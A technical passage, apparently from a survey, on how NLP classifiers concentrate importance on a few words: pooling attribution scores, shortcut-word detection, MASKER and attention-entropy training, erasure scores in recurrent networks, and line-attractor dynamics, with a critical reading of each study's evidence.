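With joint training, reading only a selection lowered the score on film reviews by about five points. On FEVER, the separate BERT models scored no lower, but they selected sentences rather than individual words. On MultiRC with labels only, DeYoung and colleagues report that the selection had degenerated and did not overlap with the words that people marked, yet the score was nearly as high as for the whole text. A good score therefore does not show that the selected words contain the evidence.

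Joint training also allows the selector, which reads the whole text, to predict the label and encode it in its choice of words. For example, it could select "the" for a positive review and "a" for a negative one. The second network would then rely on one word, even though the decision depended on the entire review. DeYoung and colleagues note that treating the selected words as a faithful explanation assumes that the two networks are independent. Separate training doesn't reward such a code, but it requires people to mark the evidence in the training texts.

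Even when the selection is faithful, its length depends partly on the penalty the designers chose. A classifier built to read five words of each review shows how accurately reviews can be classified from five words, but an ordinary LSTM or transformer trained on the same reviews may still use fifty.

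## Reliance on a few words across a whole dataset

An attribution method scores the words of one text at a time. A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on "never" usually wants a single score for that word across thousands of texts, which requires combining the scores of all its occurrences. Different ways of combining them can rank the same words in opposite orders.

### Pooling scores by word

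*TopEx* (2023) gives the pooled importance of a word w as

g(w) = C(w) × Σ |score|

where the sum runs over every occurrence of w in the dataset. Setting C(w) to 1 gives the plain sum, and setting it to 1 divided by the number of occurrences gives the mean. Another option is to count the texts in which w has the highest score.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 reviews. "Masterpiece" appears once in each of 10 reviews and always scores 0.60, the highest score in the review. "Film" appears once in each of 800 reviews and always scores 0.02, which is never the highest score.

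| Pooling rule | "masterpiece" | "film" | Share of "masterpiece" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 6.0 | 16.0 | 27% |
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.02 | 97% |
| Number of texts in which the word comes first | 10 | 0 | 100% |

The last column is calculated as if the two words were the whole vocabulary. Every row uses the same classifier, so whether its vocabulary concentration looks moderate or extreme depends only on the pooling rule.

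Summing absolute scores favours common words, including some that have no effect on the classifier's output. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, warn that a function word like "the" can accumulate enough noisy scores to reach a high total. If the true importance of "film" is zero and its 800 scores are errors of size 0.02 with random signs, their absolute values still add up to 16. Adding the signed scores would reduce the total to about 0.6, but it would also hide the importance of a word like "unpredictable", whose positive scores for a plot and negative scores for a car's steering would cancel out.

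The mean has the opposite weakness, because a director's name that occurs once and happens to score 0.70 would outrank "masterpiece". Setting a minimum frequency helps. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, report only words found in more than 1 per cent of texts, a rule that would narrowly exclude "masterpiece" here. Counting the texts in which each word ranks first avoids most of the noise from common words, but it misses a word that always comes a close second.

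Mor and colleagues try to correct for frequency directly. They start from anchors. A word is an anchor in a text if the classifier nearly always keeps its label when a language model rewrites other words at random and that word stays. Their estimate for a word is

q(w) = (1/α) a(w) − (1/α − 1) b(w)

where a(w) is the word's share of all anchor occurrences, b(w) is its share of all other occurrences, and α is the assumed probability that an anchor is genuine. Take α = 0.5. If "the" makes up 3 per cent of the anchors and 6 per cent of the other occurrences, its estimate is zero. If "masterpiece" makes up 2 per cent of the anchors and none of the rest, its estimate is 4 per cent. On a spam-detection task, deleting the words that ranked highest by this estimate lowered the classifier's probabilities more than deleting the top words by sum or mean.

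A single word list for a whole dataset also ignores context. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (2025) compares one list for the whole dataset with a separate list for each type of dialogue act, such as a question or a request. The separate lists explained individual predictions better in every setting tested.

### Words that predict the label and words that the classifier uses

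Du and colleagues looked at whether the words that matter most to a classifier are also the words most strongly tied to a label in the training data. They measured that tie by local mutual information:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log [p(y | w) / p(y)]

Here p(w, y) is how often word w occurs with label y, p(y | w) is the fraction of the word's occurrences that have this label, and p(y) is the overall frequency of the label. The first factor makes this measure behave like a sum. The table uses invented counts for a dataset with three equally common labels. Its last column is the number of occurrences in contradictions times the logarithm, which ranks the words in the same order as LMI.

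| Word | Occurrences | Fraction in contradictions | Count × logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 100,000 | 35% | 1,708 |
| "not" | 10,000 | 45% | 1,350 |
| "nobody" | 200 | 90% | 179 |

"Nobody" is by far the best clue to a contradiction, but "the" comes first because it is so common.

Du and colleagues ranked all words in this way for each label and defined the head as the top 5 per cent. The head was mostly stop words (very common words such as "the" and "is"), punctuation, numbers and negations. They then computed integrated gradients for every training example and recorded whether the highest-scoring words were in the head. The classifiers combined BERT with a bidirectional LSTM.

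| Dataset | Top word in the head | At least one of the top two | At least one of the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 25.3% | 51.3% | 66.0% |
| FEVER | 10.8% | 26.9% | 31.4% |

Du and colleagues conclude that the classifiers strongly prefer words in the head. But they give no chance rate, and 5 per cent of the vocabulary makes up much more than 5 per cent of the text. Under Zipf's law, a rough rule that a word's frequency is proportional to 1 divided by its rank, the most common 5 per cent of an 80,000-word vocabulary make up about 75 per cent of running text. A label's head would make up a smaller share, because it can include only words that occur unusually often with that label, but the share would probably still be large.

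Suppose 30 per cent of the words in a typical MNLI example belong to the head. Words picked at random would then give 30, 51 and 66 per cent for the three columns, very close to the reported figures. For FEVER, a rate of 12 per cent would give 12, 23 and 32. The true rates are unknown, so the classifiers may still have relied more on words in the head, but the reported percentages are not evidence that they did. If they relied much more on those words, the top word should also be in the head more often than the second word. On MNLI, the top word was in the head 25.3 per cent of the time, and when it wasn't, the second word was in the head 34.8 per cent of the time. Drawing random words from the same texts would provide the missing baseline.

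The other weakness is that the attribution ran only through the layers after BERT, and BERT's output vectors already mix in context. The top word was in the second sentence of the MNLI pair for 75.8 per cent of entailments, 94.6 per cent of contradictions and 96.3 per cent of neutral pairs. Du and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier neglects the first sentence. Chance is a less likely explanation here, since the second sentence is usually shorter. However, BERT could have compared the two sentences and stored the result at positions in the second, which would produce the same scores. Running integrated gradients back to the word vectors that enter BERT would help distinguish the two explanations.

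The better evidence of shortcuts in this study is a drop in accuracy, which can be interpreted without an attribution method. BERT's accuracy on FEVER fell from 85.1 per cent on ordinary test data to 54.0 per cent on a set built so that each shortcut word occurs with both the "support" and "refute" labels.

Du and colleagues also proposed a remedy. They gave each training example a shortcut degree b between 0 and 1, which is higher if one of its top two words is in the head and if its scores after the first epoch (one pass through the training data) resemble its final scores. The second part reflects their view that networks learn shortcuts first. They then trained a new network partly on softened versions of the old network's probabilities:

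sⱼ = pⱼ^(1−b) / Σₖ pₖ^(1−b)

With b = 0.5, probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 become 0.68, 0.16 and 0.16. With b = 1, all three become one third. The table gives accuracy for BERT, including a control with the shortcut degrees shuffled among the examples. The hard MNLI pairs are those that a classifier given only the second sentence gets wrong, and HANS consists of artificial pairs designed to expose reliance on word overlap.

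| Test set | Ordinary training | Softened by shortcut degree | Shuffled degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.20 | 84.39 | 84.18 |
| MNLI, hard pairs | 75.38 | 77.12 | 73.66 |
| HANS | 52.17 | 58.03 | 55.28 |

More than half of the gain on HANS also appeared with shuffled shortcut degrees, so that part probably came from softer labels in general. On the hard pairs, the network trained with shuffled degrees did worse than one trained the ordinary way, which suggests that the degrees carry some information about which examples to soften.

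### Training a classifier to use more of the text

MASKER, short for masked keyword regularisation, tries to reduce reliance on keywords during training. Moon, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *MASKER*, first train an ordinary classifier and pool its attention weights by word, averaging within each text and summing over texts. The words with the highest totals become the keywords, ten for every label in the dataset. They then train a new classifier with two additional losses:

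L = L(label) + λ₁ L(keywords) + λ₂ L(uniform)

For the keyword loss, they hide each keyword with a probability of 0.5, and the network has to reconstruct the hidden keywords from the other words. For the uniform loss, they hide each of the other words with a probability of 0.9, and the network has to assign equal probabilities to all labels. This is meant to stop the network from being confident when little more than keywords is left, much as entropy training did for texts shortened by input reduction.

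The table gives accuracy on reviews from the training dataset and from others. Food is a collection of food reviews.

| Trained on | Tested on | BERT | BERT with MASKER |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | IMDB | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| IMDB | SST2 | 85.9 | 88.1 |
| IMDB | Food | 92.9 | 93.6 |
| SST2 | SST2 | 92.5 | 92.3 |
| SST2 | IMDB | 85.7 | 88.4 |
| SST2 | Food | 87.6 | 89.2 |
| Food | Food | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| Food | SST2 | 67.6 | 80.0 |
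| Food | IMDB | 77.3 | 85.6 |

MASKER left accuracy on familiar data about the same and raised accuracy on unfamiliar data in all six cases. It also made it easier to recognise texts that belong to none of the labels. Moon and colleagues measured this by AUROC, the probability that a familiar text gets a more confident prediction than an unfamiliar one. For a classifier of newsgroup posts, with film reviews as the unfamiliar texts, AUROC rose from 87.0 to 98.6 per cent.

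It is less clear that these gains came from reducing reliance on keywords. Moon and colleagues also tried the uniform loss alone with keywords chosen at random. When the model was trained on food reviews and tested on SST2, accuracy was 64.6 per cent for BERT with neither additional loss and a slightly different output layer, 79.5 with random keywords and 80.0 with the full method. Over the six transfers, random keywords gave between 32 and 97 per cent of the full gain, so much of the benefit seems to come from training on incomplete texts, whichever words are missing. Moon and colleagues did not compute a concentration index before and after, so the experiments don't show that importance became more evenly spread.

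Attanasio and colleagues add a reward for spreading attention. For each token, they average the attention weights over heads, apply a softmax to get shares, and compute the entropy of those shares. The training loss is then

L = L(label) − α Σₗ Hˡ

where Hˡ is the average entropy in layer l. This entropy has a very narrow range, because the attention weights have already passed through one softmax. Even if a token in a 20-token text gives all its attention to one other token, the second softmax leaves that token with a share of only 12.5 per cent, and the effective number of tokens is 19.2 out of a possible 20.

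The method was tested on three hate speech datasets. F1 measures how well the classifier detects hateful posts in ordinary test data. AUC measures how well it ranks hateful sentences above harmless ones in artificial test sets. These sentences are made by filling templates such as "I hate all ___" and "I love all ___" with names of groups. Random ranking would give an AUC of 50.

| Dataset | F1, BERT | F1, spread attention | AUC, BERT | AUC, spread attention |
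|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misogyny, English | 70.2 | 70.8 | 71.0 | 80.1 |
| Misogyny, Italian | 83.6 | 84.7 | 47.3 | 48.6 |
| MLMA, several targets | 70.1 | 91.9 | 69.4 | 74.3 |

The English AUC is the most encouraging result. In Italian, neither classifier did better than chance on the templates. The jump in F1 on MLMA is misleading because 88 per cent of the test posts are hateful, so labelling every post hateful would give an F1 of about 93.6.

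Attanasio and colleagues also use attention entropy to find words on which an ordinary classifier depends too much. They average the entropy over all occurrences of each word. For English misogyny detection, "girls", "stupid" and "trying" had some of the lowest averages. However, low entropy for "girls" means that its vector draws on few other tokens, and the label may or may not depend on that vector. For the same reason, training that spreads attention does not guarantee more even erasure scores.

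### Following the scores during training

A classifier's reliance on particular words can change from one epoch to the next while its accuracy barely moves. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, measures this change, called drift, by computing gradient-times-input shares for the same 500 texts after every epoch:

D(t) = average over texts of [1 − ρ(shares at epoch t, shares at epoch t − 1)]

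where ρ is the rank correlation. The stabilisation point is the first epoch t at which the mean of D(t) and D(t + 1) is no higher than the median drift of the whole run.

Dhayalkar trained two small transformers, DistilBERT and MiniLM, for five epochs each on SST2 and on QNLI, a dataset that pairs questions with sentences that may answer them. The stabilisation point was epoch 3 in every run, and accuracy at that epoch was 0.2 to 1.0 points below its peak. In further runs with planted words that indicated the label in most training texts, the stabilisation point was also epoch 3 every time. In a representative run, the planted word's share of importance peaked near that epoch.

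The agreement among the runs is weaker evidence than it looks, because any five-epoch run with steadily falling drift stabilises at epoch 3, whatever the classifier has learned. Such a run has four drift values, D(2) to D(5), and their median is the mean of D(3) and D(4). The rule computes this same mean for epoch 3. For epoch 2, it computes the mean of D(2) and D(3), which is always higher than the median. The drift curve is more informative than the stabilisation point, but it too is based only on ranks. A classifier could double the share of "masterpiece" without changing any word's rank, and its drift would be zero.

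The meaning of stable scores is also unclear. Dhayalkar treats them as a sign that the classifier has settled on its evidence, while Du and colleagues count early stability towards an example's shortcut degree. Both could be right, since a classifier can settle on a shortcut.

### Whether concentration is a fault

Moon and colleagues regard reliance on a few keywords as a fault in its own right. In their example, a classifier that identifies texts about the company Apple by its name would misclassify "I ate an apple this morning" and miss an article that mentions only Tim Cook. A misspelling can also easily mislead a classifier with a flipping set of one word. These are good reasons to prefer a classifier that can use several pieces of evidence when a text contains them.

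Some texts contain only one relevant word. In the review "A masterpiece. I saw it on Tuesday with my brother", that word is "masterpiece", and a classifier that spread importance evenly over all ten words would be using a lot of irrelevant material. The improvement Moon and colleagues describe with MASKER is a change to better keywords. When they examined the most influential words in networks trained on food reviews, the ordinary network relied on words such as "moonlight", while the improved one relied on words such as "astonishing".

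Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, found that concentration was associated with better performance in a related setting. They trained simple linear classifiers on the internal activity of language models to recognise relations between two named things, such as "part of". For each relation, they counted the attention heads needed to account for 95 per cent of the total importance. Relations that needed fewer heads had higher precision. This is only a correlation, and it concerns attention heads instead of words. Relations with a narrow range of possible answers also had higher precision, so the easy relations may simply be the ones whose signal sits in few heads. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that concentration is generally a bad sign.

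A classifier can also spread importance over many words that are all bad evidence. Suppose all the negative reviews in a training set come from one website and all the positive ones from another. A network could learn dozens of small differences in spelling, punctuation and vocabulary between the sites. Its effective number of words would be high, and deleting any one word would not change its labels, but it would fail on reviews from a third site.

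*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) documents clues that are spread out in this way. Its data are 311 records of multi-step tasks, each with one step annotated as the error. A simple classifier that uses only words and word pairs, and scores each step without looking at the others, found the annotated step in every record. After recurring phrases such as "Repetitive loop" were removed, a retrained version still found it in 306 records. The label was therefore predictable from many words besides the conspicuous ones. A concentration index would not flag a classifier that relied a little on each of them.

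Penalizing concentration could make a network worse by pushing it away from one good word and towards many weak associations. Concentration shows how much the network depends on a word, so it is a reasonable guide to which words to check first. The scores don't show whether a word is good evidence, because that depends on the task and on texts from other sources.

### What makes a word a shortcut word

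For a classifier to rely on a shortcut word, the word must be associated with a label, the classifier must use it, and the association must fail outside the training data. The procedure of Ravuru and Srivastava covers the first two conditions. A pattern has to pass two tests before they edit it out of texts, the step described in the first section:

1. Test whether the pattern is associated with a label in one part of the training data, and repeat the test on another part to rule out coincidence.
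2. Take the texts that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. See whether the classifier predicts the associated label for them more often than it does for comparable texts without the pattern.

The second test alone is not enough, because other words that often appear with the pattern could cause the errors. The edits help rule that out.

"Masterpiece" could pass both tests and the editing step. It is associated with positive reviews, a classifier may wrongly label a sarcastic review positive because of it, and replacing it with "very good film" may lower the probability of a positive label. But few people would call it a shortcut word, since it means the same thing in reviews from any source. Ravuru and Srivastava reduce this problem by asking a language model only for patterns that are not logically necessary to the task, and by optionally filtering out patterns so common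 under one label that they may be part of that label's definition. Both measures depend on somebody's judgement of what the task is.

Testing the third condition requires other data, such as test sets in which the suspected word occurs equally often with each label. Ravuru and Srivastava also retrained the last layer of their MNLI classifiers on examples balanced for the confirmed patterns, which raised accuracy on HANS by up to 12.58 points. Balancing the training examples for candidate patterns did not help with sentiment, where they had confirmed none.

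## The 2016 comparison of three recurrent networks

Li and colleagues averaged erasure scores for each word to compare architectures. They trained a simple recurrent network, an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which has five labels from very negative to very positive. On whole sentences, the simple network reached an accuracy of 0.453, the LSTM 0.501 and the bidirectional LSTM 0.526. They then erased words from the test texts and recorded the relative change in the loss on the correct label. A word's score is the average of this change over all test texts that contain the word.

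Scores were higher in the more accurate networks. "Masterpiece" scored 104 in the bidirectional LSTM, 32 in the LSTM and 3.3 in the simple network. The table shows parts of each network's ranking.

| Rank | Simple network | LSTM | Bidirectional LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pathetic (8.3) | masterpiece (32) | masterpiece (104) |
| 2 | dreadful (6.2) | dreadful (32) | sweetest (47) |
| 3 | brilliant (5.6) | sweetest (14) | dreadful (44) |
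| 4 | ungainly (4.6) | pathetic (9.8) | stillborn (21) |
| 10 | masterpiece (3.3) | heady (6.1) | flawless (9.6) |
| 60 | mesmerizing (1.1) | bravely (2.7) | sparkles (3.5) |

Li and colleagues also selected ten words that express sentiment and listed their scores side by side.

| Word | Simple network | LSTM | Bidirectional LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 0.704 | 3.292 | 9.521 |
| greatest | 0.742 | 5.593 | 9.463 |
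| worst | 0.967 | 4.698 | 7.739 |
| excellent | 1.859 | 4.883 | 6.835 |
| hated | 4.338 | 3.512 | 6.557 |
| best | 0.548 | 2.448 | 4.916 |
| waste | 2.342 | 3.600 | 4.579 |
| disaster | 0.021 | 3.362 | 3.728 |
| unforgettable | 1.482 | 1.648 | 2.286 |
| love | 0.999 | 1.786 | 1.678 |

The scores of eight of the ten words follow the order of the networks' accuracies, but those of "hated" and "love" don't. "Ungainly" doesn't follow it either, scoring 4.6 in the simple network and 3.7 in the bidirectional LSTM. A histogram of all the words' scores showed the same general tendency, with more high-scoring words for the bidirectional LSTM.

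Li and colleagues concluded that the LSTMs are more sensitive to words that indicate sentiment, presumably because gates let them control the flow of information. They did not test this explanation, for example by training a version with some of the gates disabled. It also doesn't explain why "masterpiece" scored three times as high in the bidirectional LSTM as in the other, since both have the same kind of gates.

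The ranking of the networks by accuracy is fairly reliable. In *Improved Semantic Representations From Tree-Structured Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, Tai, Socher and Manning (2015) trained each network five times on the same task and reported mean accuracies of 46.4 per cent for the LSTM and 49.1 per cent for the bidirectional LSTM, with standard deviations of about one point. In *When Are Tree Structures Necessary for Deep Learning of Representations?*, Li, Luong and colleagues (2015) got a mean of 49.8 per cent from a deep bidirectional LSTM over 20 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.9. The 2016 figure of 52.6 per cent is well above all these means, so the set-up probably differed or the run was lucky. For both accuracy and word scores, the 2016 study gives one figure per network and no measure of spread.

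*Investigating how well contextual features are captured by bi-directional recurrent neural network* (2017) later used erasure to find important words in three recurrent networks trained for sequence labelling, where each word gets its own label. That task is too different for the results to confirm or overturn the treebank scores.

### The earlier heatmaps

The idea that LSTMs focus more sharply predates the erasure study by a year. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) trained the same three architectures on the treebank, with accuracies of 0.429, 0.469 and 0.488. They computed the gradient for each entry of each word vector and plotted the absolute values as heatmaps for three sentences.

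For "I hate the movie", all three networks had large gradients at "hate". That word stood out least in the simple network and most in the bidirectional LSTM, where the gradients at the other words were close to zero. For "I hate the movie that I saw last night", the simple network again had sizeable gradients at words unrelated to sentiment. The proposed explanation was the same as in 2016, that gates help a network filter out irrelevant words.

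The simple network labelled the third sentence, "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", very negative, but confidently labelled "though the plot is interesting" positive when it received that clause alone. It must therefore have used the first clause, although its gradients were large only in the second, which would suggest that it ignored "hate". Li, Chen and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation of gradients. The bidirectional LSTM had large gradients in both clauses and the LSTM mainly in the first, so the bidirectional network did not always have the narrowest focus.

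These heatmaps come closer than the 2016 word scores to measuring concentration within each text, because they compare the words of one sentence with each other. But there are only three sentences, all built around "hate", and no concentration index.

### The sign and range of the score

With S for the loss on the correct label, the formula printed in the 2016 study is the average over texts of

[S(before) − S(after)] / S(before)

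Erasing a useful word raises the loss, so this formula gives useful words a negative score, whereas the published tables show them as positive. Reading S as a log-likelihood without the minus sign doesn't help, because the sign cancels between the numerator and the denominator. The published values fit the reverse subtraction:

score = [S(after) − S(before)] / S(before) = S(after) / S(before) − 1

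Since a loss is never negative, this score cannot fall below −1, and it has no upper limit. Li and colleagues also list the words whose removal helped most, and the lowest scores are all above −1: −0.90 for the bidirectional LSTM, −0.89 for the LSTM and −0.93 for the simple network.

The score is therefore asymmetric between helpful and harmful words. In "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", erasing "revelatory" cut the bidirectional LSTM's loss to a tenth, for a score of −0.90. A word whose removal multiplied the loss by ten would score +9. A histogram of such scores has a long right tail regardless of the classifier.

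Averaging makes this worse. Suppose that erasing a word multiplies the loss by ten in half of the texts that contain it and divides it by ten in the other half. The word helps as often as it hurts, and by the same factor, but its scores of 9 and −0.9 average to about 4, which would put it among the bidirectional LSTM's 45 highest-scoring words. A network whose loss changes greatly when any word is erased will tend to have high average scores, even if the changes go in both directions.

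### The effect of confidence

The score divides by the original loss, which is close to zero when the network is confident and right. If erasing a word lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.99 to 0.80, the loss rises from 0.010 to 0.223 and the score is about 21. If the probability falls by the same amount, from 0.60 to 0.41, the score is about 0.75.

For a single text, the formula can be turned round to give the new probability:

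P(after) = P(before)^(1 + score)

The table applies this to the two extreme scores for "masterpiece", as if each came from one text.

| Score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| 104 | 0.90 | 0.00002 |
| 104 | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| 104 | 0.999 | 0.90 |
| 3.3 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| 3.3 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 3.3 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

A score of 104 may mean that the network's probability for the correct label fell to almost zero, or that it fell only from near certainty to 90 per cent. A score of 3.3 can correspond to a much larger fall than the latter.

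Confidence alone could produce differences as large as those the study found. Suppose a classifier with two labels gives a review a raw score of 2 for positive relative to negative, and the word "masterpiece" contributes 1 of the 2. The word's erasure score is then 1.5. Multiplying all the classifier's raw scores by three leaves every text's label unchanged, and "masterpiece" still supplies half of the review's raw score, but its erasure score rises to 18.6.

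Greater confidence makes importance look more concentrated, as it does with erasure scores based on probabilities. If another word in the review contributes 0.5 of the original 2, the multiplication raises the share of "masterpiece" in the two words' combined scores from 71 to 84 per cent.

The bidirectional LSTM was right more often than the other two networks, so it probably had a lower loss on many test texts before erasure, which would raise its scores. Overfitting could also raise them, since it often makes a network more confident. Li and colleagues don't report the losses before erasure, so readers can't tell how much of the gap between 104 and 3.3 comes from confidence. Comparing changes in the raw scores would avoid dividing by the original loss, but a network with larger raw scores would still have larger changes.

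### Averages over a few sentences

Many of the top words are rare. The test set has 2,210 sentences, and words like "stillborn", "dumbness" and "eye-popping" almost certainly occur in only a few of them. With so few sentences and no upper limit on the score, one sentence can determine a word's average. Suppose a word occurs in four sentences and scores 1 in three of them. In the fourth, erasing it lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.9999 to 0.96, which scores about 407. The average is then about 103, nearly the figure for "masterpiece", although the only large score comes from a sentence where the correct label still has a very high probability.

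The study does not report how many texts each average covers. It may have used phrases as well as whole sentences, since the treebank labels both and the test set has 82,600 phrases. Including phrases would raise the counts but add little new evidence, because the phrases overlap. For example, "a masterpiece", "is a masterpiece" and the full sentence would each enter the average. If single words also count as phrases, some scores would depend on how the network labels an empty text, because erasing "masterpiece" from the text "masterpiece" leaves nothing.

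A median over texts would be much less sensitive to one extreme score. Printing the number of texts next to each word would also show which ranks to take seriously.

### Larger scores and concentrated scores

In the ten-word table, the bidirectional LSTM's scores add up to 57.3 and the simple network's to 14.0. The simple network's scores are less evenly distributed across these words, however. "Hated" has 31 per cent of its total, while "wonderful" has 17 per cent of the bidirectional LSTM's. The next table adds the same calculation for each network's highest-scoring words.

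| | Simple network | LSTM | Bidirectional LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten selected words: sum of scores | 14.0 | 34.8 | 57.3 |
| Ten selected words: share of the top word | 31% | 16% | 17% |
| Ten selected words: effective number, from entropy | 7.3 | 9.4 | 8.9 |
| Ten highest words: share of the top word | 17% | 25% | 36% |
| Sixty highest words: share of the top ten | 35% | 39% | 54% |

Importance is most concentrated in the simple network when measured on the ten selected words, and in the bidirectional LSTM when measured on the highest-scoring words. Neither result shows much about the whole vocabulary. The ten hand-picked words of praise and blame leave out thousands of others, including "the" and "film", and a list of top scores leaves out every word below its cutoff. A network's scores could drop steeply within its list of top words even if most of its total importance were spread over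 common words with small scores.

The steepness of the top lists also owes a lot to the form of the score. When the network is confident of the correct label both before and after erasure, the loss shrinks exponentially as the raw score grows, so the ratio of two losses exaggerates differences between words. Taking ln(1 + score), which is the logarithm of that ratio, roughly undoes this. The top word's share of the ten highest then becomes 15 per cent for the bidirectional LSTM, 14 for the LSTM and 13 for the simple network. Most of the contrast between 36 and 17 per cent disappears. (The logarithm of an average is only a rough substitute for the average of the logarithms, which would require the scores for each text.)

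Even a full list of the pooled scores would measure only vocabulary concentration. The claim that LSTMs are better at focusing on sentiment words is about single texts, so testing it requires the scores of all the words in each text. Li and colleagues show such scores only in heatmaps of a few example sentences. They say the LSTMs' focus on sentiment words is generally clearer in these heatmaps, and that the LSTMs also gave weight to an exclamation mark that the simple network missed. Using the exclamation mark is sensible, but it spreads importance over more of the text.

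### The hotel reviews

In the same study, Li and colleagues made a second comparison using about 870,000 hotel reviews with ratings from 1 to 5 for service, location, rooms and value. To avoid reviews whose ratings all agree, they picked the 50,000 reviews for each aspect in which its rating differed most from the average of the others. They trained a bidirectional LSTM and a memory network, which uses attention over both words and sentences, and then used the policy described earlier to search for small flipping sets.

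The policy had to erase more words to change the bidirectional LSTM's rating than the memory network's. Some of the erased passages were about other aspects of the hotel or the stay in general. The bidirectional LSTM was also less accurate than the memory network on every aspect. The table gives the networks' accuracy in per cent, alongside that of two simpler classifiers (support vector machines) that use counts of single words or of word pairs.

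| Classifier | Service | Location | Rooms | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional LSTM | 37.5 | 51.4 | 29.8 | 30.5 |
| Memory network | 43.2 | 54.0 | 39.4 | 38.0 |
| Single-word counts | 40.1 | 53.8 | 42.0 | 39.0 |
| Word-pair counts | 43.2 | 53.1 | 41.1 | 46.1 |

This is the better evidence in the study that a more accurate network can depend on fewer words, because it counts words directly rather than using the relative change in loss. It is still limited, because it comes from four sample reviews. The policy also works from the classifier's own internal vectors. If the bidirectional LSTM's vectors are less informative, the policy may find worse sets for it even when a small flipping set exists.

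The low accuracy suggests that a large flipping set may instead reflect how little the network used the text. With five ratings to choose from, 29.8 per cent for rooms is not far above guessing. If a network gives the most common rating whenever it is unsure, changing that rating would take many deletions, because it never depended on many of the words.

In the treebank experiment, the bidirectional LSTM was the most sensitive of three networks to the loss of a single word, but here it was the harder of two to flip. The results don't contradict each other, because the tasks and the networks it was compared with differ, but they make it difficult to describe the bidirectional LSTM as focused or diffuse in general.

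### How recurrent networks add up evidence

Other research examines what happens inside recurrent networks as they read. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained simple recurrent networks and three gated designs (LSTMs, GRUs and update-gate networks) to separate positive from negative texts. They used Yelp reviews, IMDB film reviews and the Stanford treebank.

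The hidden state can be treated as a point in space, and fixed points are states that stay almost unchanged when the input is zero. A search for fixed points in an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews found about 500, lying along a curve of the kind called a line attractor. One end of the curve corresponds to a positive label and the other to a negative one. A word such as "delicious" pushes the state towards the positive end, and "mediocre" pushes it back. Neutral words hardly move it, so its position is a running total of the evidence.

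Near a fixed point, they could approximate the network by a linear one. The effect of a word x on the state k words later is then

Σₐ λₐᵏ rₐ (ℓₐ · Jx)

Here Jx is the immediate change a word makes to the state, and a indexes the components of that change. The product ℓₐ · Jx is the size of component a, rₐ is its direction, and λₐᵏ is the fraction left after k more words. Each component's memory, in words, is 1/|ln |λₐ||. The slowest component had a memory of about 1,000 words, and the next two had memories of about 100. Over an average Yelp review of about 175 words, the slowest keeps 84 per cent of its initial size and the next two each keep 17 per cent. Almost all the other components fade within the review.

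Because λ is so close to 1 for the slowest component, a word's effect on the final state barely depends on its position in the review. Maheswaranathan and colleagues conclude that in nearly all cases the networks mainly count positive and negative words. The linear approximation has an error of about 10 per cent per word, and these errors accumulate, so a linearised copy of the LSTM classified whole reviews much worse than the original. However, when the researchers trained a linear model directly, it was only about 3 per cent worse than the LSTM.

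The accuracies also suggest that counting words is enough to classify many texts correctly. A bag-of-words classifier adds up one weight per word and ignores word order.

| Classifier | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.37 | 88.53 | 79.74 |
| Simple network | 92.96 | 87.08 | 78.09 |
| Update-gate network | 95.67 | 87.96 | 77.74 |
| GRU | 95.84 | 86.86 | 80.25 |
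| LSTM | 95.05 | 86.93 | 80.09 |

These results weaken the gating explanation. The gated networks, the LSTM and the GRU, scored two to three points higher than the simple network on Yelp, but the simple network did slightly better than both on IMDB, where bag of words beat all three. The counting mechanism also appeared in the simple networks, which have no gates, except for one trained on Yelp whose state oscillated. None of the networks was bidirectional, so the study cannot explain why the bidirectional LSTM had the highest scores in 2016.

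Word order also affects accuracy. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) shuffled the words of Yelp reviews and found that a GRU lost about 4 points of accuracy, leaving it close to a bag-of-words classifier. The lost accuracy had depended on phrases such as "not bad". They found that "not" and "extremely" push the state off the line, into a region where the network responds differently to the next words, and that the state drifts back over 5 to 10 words. Adding effects of this kind to a bag-of-words classifier recovered more than 90 per cent of the GRU's advantage.

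A word like "not" has no fixed importance, because its effect depends on what follows. In one example from the 2016 lists, "it's a good film – not a classic, but odd, entertaining and authentic", erasing "not" cut the bidirectional LSTM's loss by 74 per cent, possibly because the effect of "not" extended past "classic" to the praise after it. In "not bad", erasing the same word should raise the loss. An average over both kinds of text is a poor measure of how far the network depends on "not" in either.

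Counting extends to tasks with more than two labels. *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues, 2020) found that networks sorting news into three topics keep their running totals in a roughly triangular region with one corner per topic. Most words moved the totals little, while "football" shifted them far towards sports. For ratings from one to five stars, which resemble the five labels of the 2016 study, the region was also flat. Results were similar for LSTMs, GRUs and update-gate networks. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) applies the same approach to networks that identify what a user wants from a request.

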